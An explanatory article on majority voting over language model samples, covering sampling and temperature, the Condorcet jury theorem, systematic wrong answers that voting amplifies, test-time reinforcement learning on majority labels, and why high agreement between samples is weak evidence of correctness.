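# Shared misconceptions that make a language model's most common answer wrong

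## What is a model's most common answer, and when can it be wrong?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same question. In majority voting, a program asks the model the question many times and returns the most common final answer. This raises accuracy on many tests because correct answers match each other, while mistakes tend to differ. On some questions, though, most of the mistakes are the same, and the vote returns that wrong answer.

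### How a model produces an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, a chunk of text that can be a whole word or part of one. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while a 12-word German title by Einstein is split into 27. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

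Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin use the example "So long and thanks for", with the choice cut down to a few words. The word "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set. If the program drew "all", the probability of "the" is now 0.77, so the chance of the two-word continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end. A sample is one complete response made this way.

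A model answers a question by the same process. Developers train models on huge amounts of text in which answers follow questions, so after "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the token "Charles" has a high probability, and so does "Darwin" after "Charles". The model doesn't look the answer up unless the developer has connected it to a search engine or some other tool. An answer is common among the samples because it is a probable continuation of the question. It is usually also true, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that.

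A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the random draws are. The model first gives each token *i* a score, *u*ᵢ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature, τ:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / τ)

The chapter *Large Language Models* in the same textbook works this out for the four words above, whose scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5:

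| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Temperature divides every score by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order, so "all" stays the most likely next word at every temperature, though its lead is very small at high ones. The most common final answer can change, however, because many different texts can end in the same answer and their combined probability can shift with temperature.

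Repeated samples differ because each token is drawn at random, and one unusual token early on changes the probabilities of everything after it. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so every run should give identical text, but in practice the texts often differ. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines. He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

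He traced the variation to rounding. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This can change the result slightly, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. With software that removed this dependence on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The Feynman runs also show why a vote has to count final answers and not whole texts. The two wordings agree about where Feynman was born, because Queens is part of New York City.

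### Chains of thought and the majority vote

Samples on a hard question vary mostly in their reasoning, which a model can write out before its final answer as a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that large models do this when the prompt contains a few worked examples, and that it substantially improves their performance on complex reasoning. For example, when asked how many cars are in a parking lot after 2 join the 3 already there, the model writes that 3 + 2 = 5 before answering 5. The written steps affect the answer because each token depends on the tokens before it.

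Developers have since trained models to write a chain of thought without examples. A setting in which a model writes a long one before answering is called a reasoning mode. The models in OpenAI's developer guide, as of November 2026, write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before they respond, and users choose how much effort the model uses. Users can no longer adjust the temperature on some of these newer models. Barolo notes that GPT-5 has an effort setting instead, and AWS's model card for *Claude Fable 5*, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, lists 1.0 as the only allowed temperature. Repeated samples from such a model vary only as much as the developer's settings allow.

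Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), from the same Google group that introduced the worked examples, proposed taking a majority vote over chains of thought in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They put worked examples in the prompt, drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, discarded the reasoning and counted the final answers. The method, which they called self-consistency, returns the most common answer. "Majority" is slightly loose, because the winner needs more votes than any other answer but not more than half of them.

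Wang and colleagues based the method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. A problem with one right answer can often be solved in several valid ways, which all give that answer, while errors can occur at many points and lead to many different answers. In one of the paper's examples, Henry cycles 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops are. When the model PaLM-540B always chose the most probable token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. The paper also prints two random samples. One subtracted both end pieces from the total (60 − 20 − 15), and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both gave the correct answer, 25.

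The gains were large for the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, voting raised PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% and a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Much of the benefit came from the first 5 or 10 samples. Weaker models gained less. UL2-20B, for example, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same problems. On a task that required joining the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored zero with or without voting.

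Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the response, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, practically the same as with plain counting. The model had given its responses nearly equal probabilities, whether they were right or wrong, so the vote relies only on how often each answer appears. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, which makes it hard to apply to essays.

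### Scattered errors and systematic errors

Whether the hypothesis holds for a given question depends on the model's answer distribution, meaning the probability it gives each possible final answer. Drawing samples is one way to estimate this distribution. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the vote settles on the most probable answer as the number of samples grows. The vote is then right only if that answer is right.

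Take two invented questions. The correct answer to both is 42, and a model answers each of them 20 times.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that answer 42 (correct) | 8 | 8 |
| Samples with a wrong answer | 12: one each for 12, 18, 24, 30, 35, 36, 40, 44, 48, 54, 60 and 84 | 12: all 36 |
| Majority vote | 42 (correct) | 36 (wrong) |
| Agreement | 40% | 60% |

The model answers each question correctly in 8 of 20 samples. On Question A, the errors are scattered over so many values that none collects many votes, and 42 wins with well under half of the samples. On Question B, the model makes a systematic error, giving the same wrong answer again and again, and 42 loses by four votes. The last row shows agreement, the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. Wang and colleagues found that higher agreement went with higher accuracy on GSM8K, but here the vote is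 wrong on the question with higher agreement.

Real answer distributions fall anywhere between these two. If the twelve errors had split into two groups of six, 42 would still have won, but it would have lost if nine of them had landed on one value. A vote can also fail without a strong shared mistake, when the right answer is so rare that a wrong one wins with three or four votes. Sometimes none of the samples has the right answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 samples per question from each of three open reasoning models on 150 math competition questions. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, at least one sample had the correct answer only 43% of the time.

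Those figures don't show whether the wrong answers were systematic. A better test is to draw a new batch of samples and see whether the same wrong answer wins again. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports such a test on workflow planning, in which a model chooses software tools and orders their steps. With Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong workflow won again on 24 of 25 tasks where the first vote had picked a wrong one. For GPT-4o-mini, the other model in the comparison, few of the votes that picked a wrong workflow were close. The winning workflow took 68% of the votes on average, and the best correct workflow came within two votes of it in only one of 18 cases. Many of the recurring wrong workflows were well formed but had a subtle error, such as the wrong choice of tool.

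We can call an error like this a misconception, using the word to describe a pattern of answers without assuming that the model has beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) uses "shared misconceptions" similarly, but for agreement between different models rather than between samples from one model. It reports that the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

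### Where the second tally occurs

Researchers have found results like Question B's on several kinds of question. Each result comes from particular models tested at a particular date, and later models often pass tests that earlier ones failed.

- Some questions touch on a popular false belief, for instance that people use only a tenth of their brains, and a model can repeat the belief because it is common in the text it was trained on.
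- An altered puzzle is a famous riddle with a small change, such as a river crossing in which the boat now has room for everyone, so that the familiar answer no longer fits.
- Other questions contain a misleading cue, as when the short distance to a car wash suggests walking there, although the car has to come along.
- Arithmetic and unit slips recur where a tempting shortcut gives a wrong number, such as taking the plain average of two speeds when the driver spent more time at one of them.
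- Counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", or deciding whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9, is awkward for a model that handles text in tokens and not in single letters or digits.
- A question with a false presupposition takes something untrue for granted, like one that asks in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, when he won only one.

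## Why does voting strengthen a wrong answer?

If a model's most probable answer to a question is wrong, taking a vote over more samples makes that answer more likely to win. The arithmetic is simplest for a question with two possible answers, such as yes and no.

### Two possible answers

Let *p* be the probability that one sample is correct, and let *n* be the number of samples, which is odd so that the vote can't tie. The majority is correct when at least (*n* + 1)/2 samples are. Adding up the binomial probabilities of those outcomes gives

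P(majority correct) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* samples are correct. Take *p* = 0.4 and three samples. The chance of exactly two correct samples is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288, and the chance of three is 0.4³ = 0.064. The majority is therefore correct with probability 0.352, which is already worse than the 0.4 for a single sample. Larger votes do worse still:

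| Samples | 1 | 5 | 21 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority correct, *p* = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Majority correct, *p* = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Majority voting picks the most common answer whether or not it is true, so a wrong answer with probability 0.6 gains as much from voting as a right one would. If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and the same wrong answer otherwise, about 40 of 101 samples will be correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. A correct majority needs 51, which is more than two standard deviations above the average.

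The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a group that decides between two options by majority vote, like a jury choosing between guilty and innocent, and it assumes that the voters are independent and each right more than half the time. Under these assumptions, larger juries do better, and their accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right less than half the time, accuracy approaches zero by the same formula.

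On a yes/no question, voting over more samples improves accuracy if *p*, the chance that a single sample is correct, is above one half, but lowers it if *p* is below one half. Descriptions of voting with language models sometimes leave out the second case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, lists as a key property of the method that accuracy "improves monotonically with N", the number of samples.

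Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out how much each two extra votes matter. They can change the result only if the two answers are one vote apart and both new votes go to the answer that is behind. Going from 2*m* + 1 samples to 2*m* + 3 therefore changes the accuracy by

C(2*m* + 1, *m* + 1) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ⁺¹ × (2*p* − 1)

At *p* = 0.4, going from one sample to three (*m* = 0) lowers accuracy by 0.048, and going from three to five lowers it by another 0.035. Every step reduces accuracy when *p* is below one half, because the factor 2*p* − 1 is negative. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) controls how long the changes continue. It is largest at *p* = 0.5, so accuracy on questions near 50% keeps changing long after accuracy on other questions has settled.

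### Many possible answers

When there are more than two possible answers, the most probable one still wins in the long run, even if it has less than half the votes. A correct answer with a probability of 30% therefore beats errors scattered over many values but loses to a single wrong answer with a probability of 40%.

How quickly this happens depends mainly on the gap between the top two answers. In the losing case the gap is 10 percentage points, so after 100 samples the wrong answer leads by 10 votes on average. Chance typically shifts that lead by about 8 votes, so the correct answer finishes ahead in roughly one run out of ten. After 400 samples the average lead is 40 votes and the typical shift is 17, so the correct answer finishes ahead less than 1% of the time. The lead grows in proportion to the number of samples, but the chance variation grows only with its square root. Halving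 the gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of samples needed for an equally reliable result.

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves this inverse-square relationship when the correct answer leads. The same calculation applies when a wrong answer leads, so if a misconception puts a wrong answer far ahead of the correct one, a few samples are enough for the wrong answer to win almost every vote.

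*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that the same gap also has a stronger effect when both answers are rare. If the top two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the runner-up is ahead after 100 samples about 13% of the time. If they have 15% and 5%, with the rest scattered among other answers, the runner-up is ahead less than 1% of the time, because fewer votes go to either answer and the difference between their counts varies less by chance.

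Some statistical methods use this kind of reasoning to decide when a program can stop sampling. *CITE* (2026) describes one that certifies, at a chosen error rate, that an answer is the model's most probable. The guarantee covers only the model's answer distribution, so for the question with a 40% misconception, such a method would correctly certify the wrong answer as the most probable.

### Independent samples and correlated errors

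People often attribute the failure of voting to correlated errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, says that self-consistency is useful when, among other things, errors "are not perfectly correlated". For any one question, the samples normally don't influence one another, because the program starts each one from the same question with fresh random draws. Voting fails because of the answer distribution that all the samples come from.

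The majority is so reliably wrong because the samples are independent. At *p* = 0.4, the majority of 101 independent samples is correct 2% of the time. If the program instead drew one sample and copied it 100 times, the majority would be correct 40% of the time.

The correlation appears when we pool different questions. Suppose a model answers half of the questions on a test correctly in 90% of samples and the other half in 30%, for an average of 60%. We pick a question at random and draw one sample. If it is correct, the question is probably one of the easier ones, and the chance that a second sample is correct rises to 75%. If the first sample is wrong, that chance falls to 37.5%. The samples don't affect each other and are related only because they answer the same question.

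Samples can depend on each other if the model's context includes its earlier answers, for instance when a user repeats a question in one conversation, or if the server reuses some hidden state between calls. Drawing each sample separately removes this dependence, but it doesn't correct a distribution that favors a wrong answer.

Jury theorems for people have a related difficulty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that assuming voters are independent is in fundamental tension with assuming they are competent. A language model's samples on a single question are independent, but the model may be right less than half the time. It may be right more than half the time when averaged over a whole test, but the samples are no longer independent. A good average score therefore doesn't justify applying Condorcet's favorable result to every question.

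### Mixing easy and hard questions

Voting can help on some questions in a test and hurt on others. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, call a question easy if the vote becomes correct with unlimited samples, and hard if it becomes wrong. They asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions up to 1,000 times each. On a set of 500 claims to fact-check, accuracy first rose with the number of samples and then fell. Measured separately, accuracy rose on the easy claims and fell on the hard ones. On one hard claim, GPT-3.5 chose the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time.

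A small calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and 60% of the questions are easy, with *p* = 0.85, while 40% are hard, with *p* = 0.4.

| Samples | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.711 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.290 | 0.709 |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.670 |
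| 101 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.608 |

Accuracy peaks at five samples. By 21 samples the gain is gone, and with unlimited samples accuracy falls to 0.600, the share of easy questions. Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly and then levels off, while accuracy on the hard ones, where a single sample's chance of being right is closer to 50%, keeps falling. Chen and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of samples in such a mixture, which gives 5.2 here.

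Voting can raise accuracy only if the test has enough easy questions. Going from one sample to three gains 8.9 percentage points on each easy question and loses 4.8 on each hard one, so easy questions have to make up more than about 35% of this test. (The paper prints this condition backwards in its theorem, but the simulations agree with the calculation.) Accuracy can also fall first and rise later. This can happen if the model is right 65% of the time on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, because the vote then settles quickly on hard questions and slowly on easy ones.

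We can't predict from single-sample accuracy alone how accuracy will change with more votes. Liu plots five invented tests on which a model is right 75% of the time with one sample. As votes are added, accuracy stays constant on one test, falls quickly on another, rises slowly on a third, and changes direction on the other two. For example, a model that always gets five of eight questions right and gets the other three right a third of the time also scores 75% with one sample, but voting lowers its accuracy toward 62.5%.

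Average accuracy can therefore rise even when voting lowers accuracy on a group of questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect for small models on hard science questions, so it isn't confined to invented tests.

### Predicting the gain from two responses

To predict exactly how voting will affect accuracy on a test, we would need to know *p* for every question, which takes many samples. In a second paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) shows that for yes/no decisions with known correct answers, two responses per question are enough to narrow the range of possible effects. The method records how often both responses are right, how often only one is, and how often both are wrong.

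These two invented models have the same accuracy with one sample:

| | Right 80% of the time on every question | Always right on 80% of questions, always wrong on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses right | 64% | 80% |
| Exactly one right | 32% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Accuracy of a three-sample vote | 89.6% | 80% |

Voting helps when errors vary from sample to sample, and pairs of responses show how much they vary. Three votes are certain to be more accurate than one on average if pairs with exactly one right response are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones. The first model meets this condition (32% against 4%) and the second doesn't. Moving from one vote to three also can't change accuracy by more than half the rate at which paired responses disagree, so voting can't help the second model, whose paired responses never disagree.

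Liu tested this with three small open models on two tasks: judging whether two questions are duplicates, and judging whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings reserved for the final test, both at a high temperature of 2, pairs of responses implied that three votes would gain at least 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points, and the gains observed with a third response were 3.22 and 4.65 points. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2, the two responses disagreed on only about 0.6% of examples in the sentence task, and the method gave an upper bound of 0.46 points on the gain. With one response, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.86 points behind Llama 3.1-8B at temperature 0.2, but after five votes it was 1.04 points ahead.

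The predictions are for averages, so a test can meet the two-to-one condition and still contain questions on which voting makes a wrong answer more likely. Pairs of responses are also much less useful for predicting the results of large votes than small ones. If the model's chance of answering correctly is close to 50% on nearly every question, a vote among three responses barely changes accuracy, but the result of a large vote depends on which side of 50% each question is on, which can't be determined from pairs. If a question has more than two possible answers but only one correct one, the minimum gain still holds for a vote that returns the most common answer, because an answer with more than half the votes always wins. The upper limit no longer holds, because the correct answer can also win with less than half.

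### Training on the majority answer

Voting leaves the model unchanged. If the correct answer has a probability of 30% before the vote, it still has 30% afterward, and another method might pick it out. Test-time reinforcement learning, a training method introduced in 2025 for questions without known answers, can lower that probability when the majority answer is wrong. The program draws many samples, treats the majority answer as correct, and rewards the samples that agree with it. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the rewarded responses more probable, and the cycle repeats.

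He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for one complete update. If the majority answer has probability *q*, its new probability is

*q*′ = *q* e^(1/β) / (*q* e^(1/β) + 1 − *q*)

where β is a setting that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. Whether the answer is true doesn't enter the formula. Take the misconception at 40% and the correct answer at 30%, with β = 1 to keep the numbers simple. After one update the misconception has 64%, after two 83% and after three 93%. The correct answer falls from 30% to 18%, then 8%, then 3%. A real training step covers only part of this distance, but it goes in the same direction. If the majority answer stays the same and each step increases its probability, that probability approaches 100%.

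Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* how a wrong majority grows with each round of training. The popular wrong answer earns the reward, so it becomes more common in the next set of samples, while correct answers earn nothing and become rarer. The researchers also found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the method is most likely to reinforce wrong answers on the problems where a model most needs to improve.

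Wang, Wang and colleagues reported a clear example in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a hard high-school math competition, using 32 samples per problem. Agreement among the samples rose to nearly 100%, but almost none of the majority answers were correct, and the model's accuracy eventually fell from 0.8% to zero. Because accuracy started so low, the rise in agreement is more informative than the fall in accuracy. It shows that the model became consistent without becoming correct. On MATH500, an easier set where the same model started at 50.7%, standard test-time reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 62.3%. Drawing more samples per problem would make the majority label more stable, but it wouldn't correct the label when the model's most probable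 answer is wrong.

Training on majority answers can also help at first and then do harm. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, once with majority answers and once with the true ones. At first the majority answers worked as well as the true ones or better. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps. They also trained the model on 25 problems in separate runs, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. Only three runs changed whether the model's answer was correct. The other 22 made it more confident in the answer it already gave, right or wrong.

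But training on wrong labels doesn't necessarily damage the rest of the model. In another experiment, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model on those answers. After 100 steps, all the majority answers to these problems were wrong, and agreement kept growing. Yet the model's scores on two other math competitions improved. The researchers suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. In their tests, training on up to 128 problems left the model stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse.

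## Does agreement between samples show that an answer is right?

Programs often use agreement as a measure of confidence. A program might accept any answer that at least 80% of the samples share and send the other questions to a person or another model. How well this works depends on how often wrong answers reach 80% too. Let *r* be the share of right answers that reach the threshold, and *w* the share of wrong answers that do. By Bayes' rule,

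odds that an answer above the threshold is right = odds that any answer is right × *r* / *w*

In practice, *w* can be more than half. If all errors were scattered, it would be close to zero, and high agreement would almost prove an answer right.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance exam questions and on calculations from financial tables. They asked each question again in three altered forms, for instance with the options reordered or the text translated, rather than resampling the same prompt. They then scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

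| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Here *r* is 93% and *w* is 60%, so high consistency multiplies the odds of being right by only about 1.5. The models were right 91% of the time overall and 94% of the time when they were consistent. On a test where they were right half the time overall, the same *r* and *w* would make them right 61% of the time when consistent. Low consistency was a much stronger signal, with an error rate of 34% compared with 9% overall. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every form of the question, so a vote over the altered forms would not have corrected them.

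The paper's title refers to AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, but in this test the models answered the questions themselves. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that a panel of ten AI judges provides about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, because their errors overlap.

### Errors that appear in every sample

To measure agreement between answers written as sentences, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare their meanings. Their program draws ten answers and puts two in the same group if each one implies the other. It then computes

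*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the answers in group *i*. (The standard version uses the model's probabilities instead of simple counts.) This number, the semantic entropy, is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ. A high value suggests that the model is making something up. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

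Researchers usually score such a method by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, against 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample. They note that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

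Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often this exception occurs. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as the model's answer at temperature 0. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors, so self-consistent errors were a larger share of their total.

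The researchers next tested several detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each method's AUROC on self-consistent errors with its AUROC on an equal number of other errors. The ranges cover all four models and both sets of questions.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
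| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe combined with a probe of a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly in the first column, because Tan and colleagues had selected errors on which the samples agree. Its score can fall below 0.5 because samples of a right answer sometimes vary in meaning, which makes the right answer look more suspicious than the wrong one. The other methods don't compare samples, so their results are more informative. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors resemble right answers in other ways too.

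A probe is a small neural network trained on answers already marked right or wrong. It takes the numbers inside the language model at the last token of an answer and estimates whether the answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe adds a second language model, which processes the same question and answer, and a second probe trained on that model's internal numbers. The final score is a weighted average of the two estimates:

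score = (1 − λ) × estimate from the first model + λ × estimate from the second

The researchers chose λ by testing different values on separate data. With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model and Llama-3.1-70B as the second, the best λ was 0.85, and the AUROC on self-consistent science errors rose from 0.83 to 0.88. Most of the useful information came from the second model. The method works partly because the two models often make different self-consistent errors. It requires labeled examples and access to both models' internal numbers, which companies usually don't provide for their commercial models.

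### Agreement on hard science questions

Much of the evidence about agreement comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the set contains only questions that two experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Random guessing scores about 25%.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the samples, writing their own prompts and drawing 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and the math competition AIME. Several participants often ran the same question, and Ding counted each run as a separate entry.

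In every comparison, majority answers were correct more often when agreement was higher, but the relationship was weak. Ding measured it with a rank correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always rise together. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The next table shows the GPQA results for a threshold of 0.8. The last column can be calculated from the others and each model's overall accuracy.

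| Model | Average agreement | Entries at 0.8 or higher | Majority wrong in those entries | Majority wrong in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 0.79 | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement, but 48% of its majority answers with high agreement were wrong. It was no more accurate overall than mini on the same questions (48% against 52%). High agreement multiplied its odds of being right by about 1.2, compared with about 1.9 for mini with a chain of thought. A program that accepted answers at 0.8 agreement would therefore have accepted more answers from GPT-4.1 than from mini, and a larger share of them would have been wrong.

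Because nobody had recorded which exact model versions the participants used, Ding repeated the comparison in May 2026 with fixed versions from April 2025, on 48 questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82), but each was right on 48% of the questions. The errors didn't depend on one person's prompt, since on 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a strongly favored wrong answer.

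Some of this agreement depended on the order of the options. Ding took 48 questions, shuffled the options in two random ways and drew 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was right on 50% of the questions in the original order and 29% in the shuffled orders, compared with 46% and 39% for GPT-4.1. The drops are uncertain with so few questions, but the majority answer often changed. It had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose the letter D only about 15% of the time, whatever option it labeled. When all the samples use one order, any such preference affects them all, so they can choose the same letter without agreeing much on the science.

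Ding also drew ten samples per question from three Claude models on 48 GPQA Diamond questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had an agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. That error rate was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5. So wrong answers with high agreement are not limited to OpenAI's models. But the test is too small to rank the Claude models. Opus and Sonnet differed by only about two questions in overall accuracy, and Ding couldn't control the temperature.

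### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* compares a single sample with a vote over 64 samples on all of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Both can be true because, as in the earlier mixture of easy and hard questions, voting can gain more on one question than it loses on another. In these ten invented questions, a wrong answer leads on the first six and the right answer leads on the other four:

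| Number of questions | Right with one sample | Right with a large vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% |
| Average of all 10 | 39% | 40% |

Voting lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions but raises the average slightly. In the real data, the largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

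The headline percentages sound worse than they are because they count a loss of one point the same as a loss of 47, and they mostly reflect how hard the test was for these models. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and voting lowers accuracy on every such question unless single samples were never right. A model with a random favorite among the four options would do even worse, because its favorite would be wrong three times out of four. Llama's single-sample accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its result is less surprising than Qwen's.

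The paper also tested whether a program could identify which questions are worth voting on. Under one rule, the program drew eight samples, returned their most common answer if at least 75% of them gave it, and otherwise took a vote over 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as voting on every question. If the program had used the right answers to choose the best number of samples for each question, it would have reached 48.6% and 44.0%. Those figures are somewhat too high because they use the same samples to choose the number and to measure the result.

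Part of the failure lies in the rule itself. If six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer, so the rule saves samples but rarely changes the result. Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy:

| Agreement | Qwen majority right | Llama majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 34% | 30% |
| 50% to under 75% | 28% | 33% |
| 75% or more | 53% | 29% |

Only Qwen's top group stands out, and even there the majority answer was wrong almost half the time. The paper's current version withdraws an earlier explanation for this and does not identify a cause.

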